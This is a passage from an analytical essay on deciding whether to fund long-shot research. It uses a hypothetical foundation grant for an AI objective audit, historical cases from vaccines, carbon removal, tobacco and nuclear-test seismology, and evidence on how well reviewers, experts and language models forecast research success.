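The model can include that worry. Suppose a government thinks spending has a 40 per cent chance of working as in the main example and a 60 per cent chance of doing nothing. Unlimited spending would then remove an expected 20 per cent of the danger, instead of 50 per cent. Jones reports that the best spending in that case is 5.9 per cent of GDP. If the chance that spending works is below about one in four, his equation puts the best spending at zero. So even with extinction at stake, the asymmetry argument can fail at a probability of success that few people would call negligible.

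### Researchers can cost more than their salaries

People who make the asymmetry argument usually measure the cost of a search by the money spent on it. But suppose only a few people have the skills to work on the audit, and four of them would leave other projects to do it. If their other work would have been worth $12 million, the world loses that much, even though the grant is only $3 million. That loss is larger than the audit research's expected value of $10 million.

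Supporters of the research can reply that money increases the supply of researchers. A large grant may attract people from other fields or persuade students to enter this one. The vaccine case offers some indirect support. Many experts believed there were hard limits on how much manufacturing capacity could be added in time, but by the end of 2020 capacity exceeded early forecasts. Ahuja and colleagues found that the world's net benefits were about twice as large if supply could expand easily.

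This reply depends on the deadline. Castillo and colleagues suggested that governments ask firms for bids to learn how much capacity they could add and at what price. A foundation can similarly ask who would do the research and what they would otherwise be doing. If the team will train new people over five years, the grant uses up little of the existing supply of researchers, but the training won't help a developer who needs the audit next year.

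### Many proposals pass the same test

Even if researchers were plentiful, a funder would usually have more proposals than money. Peirce's rule of comparing returns then matters more than whether each proposal is worthwhile by itself. Suppose the foundation has $3 million and these three proposals, with figures invented for illustration:

| Proposal | Cost | Chance of success | Value of success | Expected value | Expected value per dollar |
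|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit for any unintended objective | $3 million | 5% | $200 million | $10 million | $3.33 |
| Test for one kind of unintended objective | $1 million | 10% | $60 million | $6 million | $6.00 |
| Mathematical guarantee of good behaviour | $2 million | 0.1% | $5 billion | $5 million | $2.50 |

Every proposal has an expected value above its cost. The full audit has the highest, but for the same $3 million the foundation can fund the other two and expect $11 million of benefits. It should do so if the figures are right. But the $11 million assumes a 0.1 per cent chance of finding the mathematical guarantee, which few people could tell from a 0.05 per cent chance. At 0.05 per cent, the pair is worth only $8.5 million and the audit is the better choice.

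The same comparison applies to how much to spend on a single programme. In the vaccine model, the first half of the best budget would bring the world $109 of benefits per person for about $18, or about $6 per dollar. The second half would add only $28 for another $18, or about $1.50 per dollar. The second half is still worth more than it costs, but a government that could get $2 per dollar elsewhere should not spend the whole budget on vaccines.

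One answer to this objection is that the budget does not have to be fixed. If a government can borrow cheaply and has several projects that would each repay their costs many times, it should fund all of them. Castillo and colleagues made this point about governments that considered their budgets too strained to pay for vaccines. Citing the IMF, they noted that governments were spending about $1.5 trillion a month on fiscal support during the pandemic, and that faster vaccination would reduce this spending. A foundation with a fixed endowment has less freedom, and even a government cannot increase the supply of experts by borrowing money, so these funders have to rank their options.

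### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

In Jones's model, counting one future population the size of today's raises the stakes and lowers the chance of success needed to justify spending from about 25 per cent to about 8 per cent. Counting a thousand such populations would lower it to roughly one in 8,000. If people can choose the stakes freely, they can justify any project with a chance of success above zero.

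Bostrom (2009) presented this problem as a story in *Pascal's mugging*, a title taken from Yudkowsky's name for the problem. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, who thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has magical powers and will keep his word. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal's expected gain is 100 happy days, against the one he would lose, so he hands over the wallet. A grant applicant could do the same by asking the foundation how likely it thinks the project is to succeed, then promising a benefit large enough to justify the grant.

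A funder's most useful defence is to assign a lower probability to a promise the larger it is. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, points out that Bostrom's Pascal does this earlier in the story, when he doubts that the mugger could repay 20,000 livres, and that the mugger doesn't object. If doubling the promise halves the chance that it is true, the expected value stays the same and the applicant gains nothing by exaggerating. Pascal could also ask why he should expect a reward for giving up the wallet when another stranger might equally well reward him for keeping it.

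These defences work less well when the large stakes are credible. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the magic with plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic estimates of how everyday actions might affect it. A similar case can arise in research. A method to prevent human extinction would have enormous value, and a funder cannot dismiss that value as a mugger's invention.

Some philosophers would ignore outcomes whose probability is small enough. Bradley Monton defends this position in *How to Avoid Maximising Expected Utility* (2019). It would let Pascal keep his wallet when a mugger promises him a huge but very unlikely reward, and it matches how many people behave. But any cutoff has strange effects. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, observes that people who exclude unlikely possibilities become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller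 one, and between a bad outcome and a much worse one, as long as the probabilities are all below the cutoff. The result can also depend on how someone describes the options. Suppose a funder with a cutoff of one in 1,000 is considering ten methods, each with a one in 5,000 chance of working. The funder would ignore each method separately but take seriously a programme that tries all ten, because the chance that at least one works is about one in 500 if the methods are independent.

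Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) takes the opposite side. He imagines a donor with $2,000 who can either save one life for certain by buying bednets against malaria, or fund research that has a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future. The principle he defends, which he calls Fanaticism, holds that for any probability above zero, however tiny, and any modest gain, there is some prize, still finite, so large that a chance of winning it at that probability is better than getting the modest gain for certain.

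One of his arguments starts with a certain gain that you can exchange for a 99 per cent chance of a vastly larger one. That seems a good trade, and so does the next, which again reduces the chance by one hundredth and vastly increases the prize. After about 1,375 such trades, your chance of winning anything is one in a million. To avoid ending up there, you must refuse one of the trades, even though each looked attractive on its own.

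Many people find the conclusion absurd, but Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. He cites evidence that jurors were just as likely to convict based on fingerprints when the chance of a false match was one in 100 as when it was one in a million. That weakens the case for trusting this reaction, though it doesn't show that the principle is true.

In most cases, a funder does not have to choose between Monton and Wilkinson. Wilkinson's principle implies that a large enough prize exists, but not that any particular proposal offers it. The funder still needs evidence for both the probability and the prize. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) continues Bostrom's story by having a friend advise Pascal to allow for mistakes in his estimates of expected value. This advice matters most at very low probabilities. If a funder cannot tell whether a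 method has a one in a million or one in a billion chance of working, its estimate of the expected value could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

Acting on a small probability can still be reasonable when there is evidence for it. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on some unlikely dangers to voting in an election. One vote very rarely decides the result, but people can use past elections and opinion polls to help estimate the chance that it will. The 4 per cent estimate for an early DNA vaccine was also based on historical records and experts' judgement.

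The number of similar decisions also matters. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that, over a long series of choices, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer always to take the option with the highest expected value. Suppose a foundation makes 100 independent grants that each have a 5 per cent chance of success. It can expect about five successes, and the chance of having none is less than 1 per cent. If each grant instead has a one-in-a-million chance, even 1,000 grants would leave a 99.9 per cent chance that all of them fail. The long-run argument then gives the foundation little reassurance, because the foundation will never make enough grants to expect a success.

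### When the argument succeeds

Because the probability of success and the size of the gain are both uncertain, a funder should test the asymmetry argument using the lowest value of each that it considers plausible. With its maximum spending fixed, it should then compare the research with the best other use of the money and people. If the research is still the better option and does no serious harm, the argument succeeds, and more precise estimates would not change the decision.

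Early spending on vaccine capacity largely passes this test. When Ahuja and colleagues raised the price of capacity from $10 to $40 per course, the best plan included only about a quarter as much capacity, but its expected benefits to the world were still $86 per person, against a cost of $38. Even half those benefits would exceed the cost. The case for the last part of the budget is weaker because its return was already much closer to its cost.

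The foundation's audit is a closer case. Suppose its advisers put the chance of success between 2 and 10 per cent, the possible gain is $200 million, and the best other use of the money and researchers is worth $8 million. The project then needs a 4 per cent chance of success to match that alternative. The advisers' range extends both above and below 4 per cent, so the small cost and large possible gain do not settle the matter, and the foundation needs a better forecast.

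## Can paying for the search do harm?

Paying for a search can do harm if other people change their plans because it is under way. They may relax a precaution because they expect the method to work, put off a decision until the researchers finish, or replace a good safeguard with a method that only half works. The first premise of the asymmetry argument is that a funder who searches and finds nothing loses only a small, bounded sum. That may be true of the funder's own money, but the total loss also includes any harm those changes do.

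A funder can include this harm in the calculation. Suppose the foundation's $3 million grant has a 10 per cent chance of leading a developer to skip a precaution, and skipping it does $100 million of harm if no audit arrives. With a 5 per cent chance of success, the grant has an expected benefit of $10 million and an expected harm of 0.1 × 0.95 × $100 million, or $9.5 million. A grant that seemed to be worth $7 million after costs now loses $2.5 million. If r is the probability that the search leads someone to rely on the method, and H is the harm this does if the method fails, the break-even probability rises from C/B to

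(C + rH) / (B + rH)

With these figures, it rises from 1.5 per cent to 6.2 per cent. Nobody can measure r in advance, but past cases show how reliance develops.

### Carbon removal in climate plans

Governments use integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, the energy system and the climate, to find cheap ways of limiting global warming. Many of the resulting plans assume that people will later remove huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air. The most common method in the models is to grow plants, burn them for energy, and capture and bury the carbon dioxide. *Ethics of negative emissions* reports that about 87 per cent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's scenarios for 2°C of warming, and all of those for 1.5°C, include some form of removal.

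Anderson and Peters (2016), in *The trouble with negative emissions*, examined 76 scenarios with at least a 66 per cent chance of staying below 2°C. The scenarios allowed the world to add between 600 and 1,200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2016 onwards, or 15 to 30 years of emissions at the 2016 rate. In many of them, the planned removal was about as large as this allowance, so the world could emit roughly twice as much as it could otherwise. Growing the crops for this removal would typically take one to two times the area of India. At the time, only one large demonstration facility existed.

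The models rely on removal because they often assume perfect knowledge of future technologies and give less weight to future costs. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, for example, $100 spent on removal in 50 years counts as about $9 today, so removal looks cheaper than almost any cut in emissions now. A model that assumes removal will work also leaves out the risk of failure.

Anderson and Peters argue that if carbon removal works as well as the models assume, cutting emissions more slowly in the meantime leads to only a small and temporary overshoot of the temperature goals, but if it fails, the world could be heading for something like 4°C. Poor communities that emit little would suffer most from that failure, and they are mostly not the people who save money by relying on removal. Even so, Anderson and Peters write that governments could reasonably fund the research, and perhaps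 deploy the results, while planning their emissions cuts as if removal would not work at scale.

A letter to the journal *Science*, reproduced in Geoengineering Monitor's *Responses to the trouble with negative emissions*, objected that calling carbon removal an unjust gamble would sideline potentially important options. Another response compared removal to a life preserver, which is worth throwing to a drowning person even if the rescue may fail. According to Geoengineering Monitor, Anderson and Peters answered that relying on removal was more like letting someone jump into a raging torrent because an undeveloped technology might save them. Both analogies can be right, because there is good reason to develop removal and also good reason not to emit more in the expectation that it will work.

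Refusing to rely on carbon removal also has a downside. In a statement published by the University of Manchester, Anderson said that without removal, the world economy would have to stop emitting carbon dioxide within a decade to keep warming to 1.5°C. A government that thinks this is impossible must either count on removal or admit that it expects to miss the goal.

It is harder to show that the promise of removal has led to smaller emissions cuts. The main historical case is *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets* (McLaren and Markusson, 2020), which traces climate policy through five phases since 1992. Governments moved from a goal of stabilising greenhouse gases to percentage cuts, then to limits on concentrations, total emissions and finally temperature. McLaren and Markusson argue that in each phase a technology was first promised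 as a cheaper way to meet the target, and then became indispensable because governments had delayed other measures.

Their clearest example is carbon capture at fossil fuel power stations, which was supposed to cut a station's emissions by up to 90 per cent. In the early 2000s it was little used outside research facilities. Yet the promise that new stations would be "CCS-ready", meaning ready for carbon capture and storage, made it easier to keep building them. This is a case of reliance because a power station goes on emitting whether or not anyone fits the equipment.

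The evidence for a general effect is weaker. McLaren and Markusson draw mainly on British examples and do not estimate how much governments would have cut emissions without the promises. Governments had other reasons for delay, including cost and a preference for measures that did not threaten economic growth. Delay also influenced the promises, as McLaren and Markusson accept. As emissions kept rising, modellers had almost no way to meet the targets except to add removal. McLaren and Markusson also say that people may have made the promises in good faith.

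Anderson and Peters themselves report that many policy-makers did not understand how much removal the models assumed, and that climate policy discussions hardly mentioned it. Officials who did not know about the assumption could not have deliberately cut less because of it, but it could still have affected them indirectly by making a target look achievable with slow cuts. So there is good evidence that climate plans came to depend on an unproven method, but much less about how much this raised carbon dioxide emissions.

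### Research as a reason to wait

Research can also give people who oppose a costly measure a reason to delay it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses tobacco as its main precedent. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the United States Congress: "We should take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence." S. J. Green, British American Tobacco's head of research in the 1960s and 1970s, helped organise the company's campaign to delay action. After leaving, he wrote that a demand for scientific proof was "always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues draw on the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway to describe the same pattern in disputes over acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change.

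They fear that calls for "evidence-based" AI policy could have the same effect. But there is a serious case for those calls. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argue that governments should require a high standard of evidence about the risks before adopting policies that commit them heavily. The investor Martin Casado first wants to know what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. If a rule is expensive and hard to repeal, it makes sense to check that it addresses a real problem.

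Whether to wait depends largely on how long the research will take. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a product is harmful. Banning it would waste $60 million if it is harmless, while each year without a ban does $20 million of net damage if it is harmful. If a one-year study would show whether it is harmful, the expected cost is $10 million for waiting and $30 million for an immediate ban, so the government should wait. If the study would take four years, the expected cost of waiting rises to $40 million, and the government should ban the product immediately.

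The danger is that the study may always seem to need one more year. Each extension has an expected cost of $10 million, less than the $30 million cost of acting, so waiting again seems better. After four extensions, the government has lost more than it would have by banning the product at the start. People who profit from the product have a strong incentive to ask for the next extension.

Casper and colleagues propose a way to regulate AI without waiting for more evidence. They separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how developers go about it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, for example, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to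 adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence. Their 15 proposals include registering powerful systems, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

This answers much of the case for waiting, which mostly concerns rules that commit governments heavily. Casper and colleagues are less convincing when they present quotations about AI next to similar ones about tobacco and climate change. A demand for more evidence can be justified in one case and an excuse in another, even when the wording is similar. They themselves warn against treating everyone who calls for evidence-based policy as a single group. Their claim that process rules cost little is easier to accept for registration than for independent risk assessments, which need expert staff and a method that works.

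The risk for the foundation is that a developer will agree to outside scrutiny only "when the audit is ready". If auditors could do a cruder but useful examination now, waiting for the better one leaves the developer unexamined in the meantime.

### When a half-working test replaces something better

A search can also produce a method that works, but not well enough for how people use it. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 systems have a serious fault, and expert reviewers currently catch 70 of them. Researchers then develop a cheap automatic test that catches 40 per cent of all faults and 40 per cent of those the reviewers miss. Neither method raises false alarms.

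| Safeguard | Faults caught | Faults missed | Chance that an approved system is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | 70 | 30 | 3.2% |
| Review and test | 82 | 18 | 2.0% |
| Test alone | 40 | 60 | 6.3% |

If developers add the test to the review, the number of missed faults falls from 30 to 18. If they drop the review because they now have a test, the number rises to 60. The research does harm overall if more than about 29 per cent of the systems lose their review. If the test catches only faults that reviewers would have caught, adding it brings no benefit, and every dropped review leads to more missed faults.

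Dropping the review could still be sensible if it is very expensive and the developer knows how many faults the test misses. The harm comes from trusting a clean result too much, which people are more likely to do after a run of good results. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings before the tenth launch, in 1986, when the shuttle was destroyed.

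A nuclear explosion in 1961 showed that a promising detection method could badly mislead its users. American and Soviet negotiators had been discussing a nuclear test ban treaty, which other countries would enforce partly by using seismographs to detect underground explosions. In February 1960 the Soviet side had proposed that inspectors should not visit the site of any event more than 60 kilometres deep, since only an earthquake could happen there. The following year the United States exploded a 3-kiloton device, GNOME, about 350 metres down in a New Mexico salt dome. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, report that the seismic signals gave an estimated depth of about 130 kilometres. Under the Soviet proposal, the explosion would have passed as an earthquake. The estimated location was also so far off that the explosion lay outside the 200 square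 kilometres that inspectors could have searched.

The error arose because seismic waves travel through the Earth's crust at different speeds in different regions. Seismologists could correct for this where they already had reliable data, but a country that wanted to cheat could choose somewhere they had none.

### Nuclear test detection: searching without relying

Defenders of research can reply that a funder can search for a method while everyone else plans without it. The United States did roughly this when it studied how to detect underground nuclear tests.

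In the summer of 1958, experts from East and West met in Geneva to decide whether a test ban could be policed. They had seismic data from only one underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test. They still agreed on a worldwide network of 160 to 170 land stations, which they expected to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more. A few months later, American officials announced that, based on new tests, the same network would identify 90 per cent of events only at about 20 kilotons or more.

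Soviet and American scientists met again in late 1959 to discuss the new data. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* reports that they disagreed entirely along national lines. The Americans related an explosion's seismic magnitude M to its yield Y in kilotons by M = 3.65 + log Y. The Soviet scientists left out data they considered unreliable and preferred M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y. A 1-kiloton explosion therefore had a magnitude of 3.65 by the American formula and 4.2 by the Soviet one. Small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, so the Americans thought the network would have to distinguish such an explosion from about 25,000 similar earthquakes a year, while the Soviet scientists estimated 3,000.

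American scientists had also calculated that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity could weaken its signal by a factor of up to 300. Hans Bethe, who supported a test ban, and Albert Latter, who opposed one, both defended the theory at the meeting. The Soviet scientists rejected it, and the meeting ended without agreement.

By then the United States had begun to pay for better methods. In September 1959 the Department of Defense started Project Vela, whose seismic branch was called Vela Uniform. Before that, American seismology had received about $0.7 million a year in national support. By 1970 the programme had spent $202 million on seismology, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). Much of this paid for instruments, including a worldwide network of about 125 standard seismograph stations.

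The government did not commit itself to a ban on the strength of this research. According to *VELA UNIFORM, the Nation's Quest for Better Detection of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, official policy was to sign a treaty only if an effective control system policed it. In February 1960 American negotiators proposed to ban underground tests only above magnitude 4.75, then thought to mean about 20 kilotons, and to conduct joint research so that the limit could be lowered later. The Soviet Union accepted the limit and the research, but also wanted all three nuclear powers to refrain from smaller tests in the meantime, which would have meant trusting a promise nobody could check.

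The countries already had some experience of this. As Sandia Lab News recounts, they had stopped testing in late 1958 with only their word to hold them to it. When the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, it began its largest series of tests up to then, which it had clearly been preparing for some time. The American laboratories were poorly prepared because they had not even been allowed to buy cable, in case it suggested that they intended to resume.

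By 1962 Vela's results were mixed. Better records reduced the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. Placing seismometers in deep boreholes made signals five to ten times clearer against the background noise. But researchers found that an explosion in loose sediment produced only a seventh of the signal of one in the volcanic rock used for earlier tests. President Kennedy wanted eight to ten inspections a year on Soviet territory, Khrushchev offered two or three, and the negotiators could not agree on a number. The treaty they signed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

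The research later succeeded. Seismologists found that when an earthquake and an explosion send equally strong waves through the Earth's interior, the earthquake produces much stronger waves along the surface. In 1963 James Brune and colleagues compared more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions and found that most of the earthquakes had surface waves 5 to 10 times larger than the largest from a comparable explosion. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s detection was as good as the United States had wanted in 1963. In 1959 an Air Force seismologist had told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was about zero.

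These advances helped make a comprehensive ban practical. The 1996 treaty text provides for 170 seismic stations. The 50 primary stations can detect events down to about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America. Ground motion at that magnitude is about 30 times smaller than at the limit proposed in 1960.

Keeping the search separate from the treaty protected the United States from relying on an unproven method, but it allowed underground testing to continue. Countries carried out more than 1,500 of these tests over the next three decades, about one a week, and the 1963 treaty did little to slow the development of weapons. In hindsight, a complete ban signed in 1963 could have been policed within a few years. But negotiators could not have known this, and the underground tests gave seismologists much of the data they needed.

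The separation did not prevent delay either. Khrushchev had complained as early as 1958 that technical talks were a way of putting off a ban. Almost 30 years passed between the advances of the late 1960s and the 1996 text. *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, an article written after new talks began in 1977, describes the remaining issues as political. *The politics of verification* (Van Der Vink and Paine, 1993) similarly concludes that the negotiations of 1982 to 1990 showed how people can misuse technical arguments for political ends. Better detection removed one objection to a ban, but governments that opposed a ban could find others.

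### Keeping a search from becoming reliance

The simplest protection, which Anderson and Peters recommend, is to plan as if the method will fail. Planners can change this assumption once the method passes a test, but they should agree on the test before they see the results. In 1959 the Soviet delegation dismissed the new American data partly because the seismographs differed from those specified the year before. Agreeing earlier on which instruments and measurements would count might have left less to argue about.

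When a method already works in part, people can rely on that part. The American offer of 1960, for example, set a limit that existing methods could supposedly enforce and provided for research to lower it. GNOME shows why the limit should allow for error, and why developers should test a method in unfamiliar conditions, especially if someone has a motive to evade it.

People also need to keep an alternative ready. When the American military chiefs agreed to support the 1963 treaty, they insisted that the country improve its monitoring and remain able to resume atmospheric tests promptly. Similarly, a government could have required the owners of "CCS-ready" power stations to close them if carbon capture was not working by a fixed date. A deadline also limits delay if a cruder measure takes effect automatically unless the research has produced something better by then, because nobody gains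 by asking for another year.

An existing safeguard should stay in place until a direct comparison shows that the new method misses no more faults, or that the savings justify the extra missed faults. Whoever saves the money should not make that decision.

A foundation can impose only some of these conditions. It can require its researchers to publish how often their audit fails and to state which uses it is unfit for, but it cannot stop a developer from skipping a precaution. It should therefore estimate how much its conditions reduce the chance of reliance, and use the remaining chance in its calculation. The $3 million grant in the example at the start of this section has a positive expected value only if that chance falls from 10 per cent to below about 7.4 per cent.

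## How well can anyone forecast whether research will succeed?

The foundation's advisers put the audit's chance of success between 2 and 10 per cent, and the grant was better than any other use of the money only if the true figure was above 4 per cent. Whether the advisers can narrow that range depends on how well people can predict the results of research. Several groups have compared predictions with actual results. Forecasters can often tell which of several similar projects will probably do better, though usually by a modest margin. There is much less evidence that anyone can predict whether an entirely new kind of method will work.

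### Grant review

The largest test uses grants from the United States National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's biggest funder of biomedical research. Panels of scientists rank the proposals, and each receives a percentile score from 0 (best) to 100 (worst). The first large analysis covered 137,215 grants funded between 1980 and 2008. It compared grants that the same panel had reviewed in the same year, and adjusted for each applicant's earlier publications, grants, experience and institution. Grants with scores about ten points worse had roughly 15 per cent fewer citations, 7 per cent fewer publications and 14 per cent fewer patents. The panels had therefore detected something about the proposals that could not be learned from the applicants' records.

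Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that group, the score explained about 1 per cent of the variation in citations. They summarised the scores' predictive power with the area under the ROC curve, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen grant from the more cited half had a better score than one from the less cited half. The result was 0.54, where perfect prediction would give 1 and a coin toss 0.5. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 0, 17 per cent produced no citations at all.

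Both results can be true because one concerns averages and the other concerns single grants. In the data that Fang and colleagues used, each extra percentile point was associated with about 10 fewer citations, so grants ten points apart differed by nearly 100 citations on average. But citations varied widely, with a standard deviation of 574 across the full sample. A difference of 100 is clear in the average of thousands of grants but almost invisible when a funder compares two. In both analyses, the panels did best at the very top of the scale. Fang and colleagues found that grants scoring 2 or better earned significantly more citations than the rest, but that scores from 3 to 20 separated the proposals poorly.

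Fang and colleagues suggest that part of the original correlation may be spurious, since newer papers attract more citations and newer grants tend to have better scores. This hardly affects the main estimates in the first analysis, because they compare grants from the same year. Their point about single grants still holds, and it matters more to a funder judging one proposal.

A signal this weak would hardly change the foundation's calculation. A value of 0.54 implies that roughly 53 per cent of projects that will succeed get a better-than-average review, as do roughly 47 per cent of those that will fail. Such a review would raise the audit's chance of success from 5 per cent to about 5.6 per cent.

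Reviewers may be even worse at judging unproven methods. Both analyses left out rejected proposals, so neither shows how many of those would have succeeded. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) notes that agencies typically average the reviewers' scores, and that more novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings. If one reviewer thinks a method could be revolutionary and another thinks it is hopeless, the average hides their disagreement and makes the method look mediocre. A funder interested in unproven methods should ask to see the separate scores.

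### Forecasts of energy costs

Grant reviewers compare proposals, usually without giving a figure that anyone can check, but forecasts of technology costs include one. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared forecasts for six energy technologies, made as if in various past years, with actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from expert elicitation, in which specialists give a range of likely costs, and others from simple formulas fitted to past data.

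One of these formulas, Wright's law, assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. If the fall is 20 per cent, a device that cost $100 when firms had made 1,000 of them will cost $64 when they have made 4,000. The other, Moore's law, assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year.

The formulas were more accurate than the experts: their ranges contained the true 2019 cost more often, and their central forecasts were closer to it. But every method underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because widespread policies, along with social and market forces, changed the whole energy sector in ways that neither the experts' forecasts nor the past data reflected. For costs in 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the formulas, even though the experts' earlier forecasts had been less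 accurate.

*A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviews of past forecasts often find them seriously overconfident, with the true value falling outside the forecast range too often.

The foundation can learn from the width of those errors, but it can't use the formulas. Wright's law requires a record of production, and nobody has produced an audit that reveals any unintended objective. The sample is also biased towards progress, because a technology that never reached the market would have no 2019 cost to compare. The energy results therefore don't show that forecasters are too pessimistic about methods that may not exist.

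### Drug trials and other reference classes

When there is no formula, a forecaster can start from a base rate, which is the share of similar past projects (the reference class) that succeeded. Drug development has one of the best reference classes. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2019) used trial records from 2000 to 2015 to estimate that 13.8 per cent of drug programmes that entered human trials led to an approved drug. The figure was 3.4 per cent for cancer drugs and 33.4 per cent for vaccines against infectious diseases.

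An investor considering a new cancer drug can start with the 3.4 per cent success rate of earlier cancer drugs and adjust it if the evidence for this drug is unusually strong or weak. Starting with that rate makes the investor less likely to be swayed by a persuasive story. If an applicant claims a 50 per cent chance of success, the investor can ask what makes this drug about fifteen times as likely to succeed as earlier ones.

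Even here, the forecaster has to choose a class of drug, and the success rate for vaccines is about ten times that for cancer drugs. Rates also change over time. In the same data, the rate for cancer drugs rose from 1.7 per cent in 2012 to 8.3 per cent in 2015. The figures cover only drugs that a company thought good enough to test in people, so they don't measure how often ideas at an earlier stage succeed.

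The forecast for the foundation's audit depends almost entirely on the choice of reference class. The audit resembles both the seismic detection of nuclear tests, which eventually succeeded, and the polygraph, whose accuracy is still in dispute after a century. It could also count as security software, which engineers build all the time. Each comparison is reasonable but suggests a different probability, so the foundation could get nearly any answer by picking the class it prefers.

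Base rates are more useful for parts of the problem than for the whole. Nobody has a record of audits for hidden objectives, but a funder may well know how often its grantees finish on time, or how often prototypes that worked on small cases went on to work on large ones. The economists who planned vaccine capacity used past records in a similar way. The foundation still has to judge for itself whether the audit is possible at all, because it can't learn that from such records.

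### Newcomb, Rutherford and fusion

People often try to settle that judgement with stories about famous experts who were wrong. In 1901 the astronomer Simon Newcomb wrote that building a machine that could carry even one man through the air at will would require discovering a new metal or a new force. The Wright brothers flew in December 1903. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting useful power from transforming atoms "moonshine". Chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus in 1938, and a team in Chicago ran the first nuclear reactor in 1942.

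Rutherford was right about the methods he knew. Firing particles at atoms used far more energy than it released, and no one had yet found a reaction that could sustain itself. His mistake was to infer from the failure of known methods that no method would work.

Experts have also been too optimistic. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that someone would find a way to control fusion energy within two decades. Fusion power stations still do not exist.

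These stories show that eminent people can be badly wrong about feasibility, but not how often. Suppose experts have called 1,000 methods infeasible. A writer could find ten striking mistakes whether the experts were wrong about 20 of those methods or 300. People also retell the surprising errors and forget the correct dismissals, such as those of perpetual motion machines.

The record of past forecasts is also biased against pessimists. A single success refutes the claim that something can't be done, but without an impossibility proof, no number of failures confirms it. The list of refuted pessimists can therefore only grow, while many correct pessimistic forecasts remain unresolved. Optimists who name a date, as Bhabha did, are easier to prove wrong. To find an error rate, researchers must collect a full set of forecasts, regardless of how they turned out, and count how many were wrong,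 as the energy study did on a small scale.

### Language models as forecasters

Recent work on AI has produced larger sets of this kind, because a language model can make thousands of predictions for little money. In most of these studies, the model compares two ideas. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of ideas from AI papers, removed the results, and asked the model which idea had scored better on a set of standard tests. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it search the earlier literature. It chose correctly for 77 per cent of 1,585 newer pairs. Without the training, it did little better than chance.

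They also gave 45 difficult pairs to 25 human experts, with five experts judging each pair. The trained model was right on 29 pairs, or 64.4 per cent. The experts' majority vote was right on 22, or 48.9 per cent, which is about what guessing would achieve. Choosing the best expert on each topic after seeing the results would have raised this to only 60 per cent.

The most relevant test for a funder used 33 pairs of ideas. One idea in each pair was new and unpublished, and researchers had spent an average of about 100 hours carrying it out. The model was right on 21 pairs, or 63.6 per cent. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because random guessing would get at least 21 right about 8 per cent of the time.

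A model's forecasting skill may also depend on training in the field. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a small model on research about language processing, and it scored 77.1 per cent on new pairs of ideas from that field. On pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and the prediction of molecular properties, it scored 45.7 per cent, and the best variant scored 49.1 per cent. An answer counted as correct only if the model gave it with the ideas in both orders, so random answers would score about 25 per cent. The drop is still large, and a method without predecessors is further from the training data than speech synthesis is.

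Predicting which of two ideas is better also does not show how much better it is. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions of the size of the effect in October 2026, using some of the strongest models then available. AI systems proposed and carried out 288 changes to working machine-learning programs, and five models then predicted the new scores. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82 per cent of the changes, and its predictions accounted for about half the variation in the results. Under a simple statistical model, a researcher who ran only the change it ranked highest could expect about 70 per cent of the gain available from the best change.

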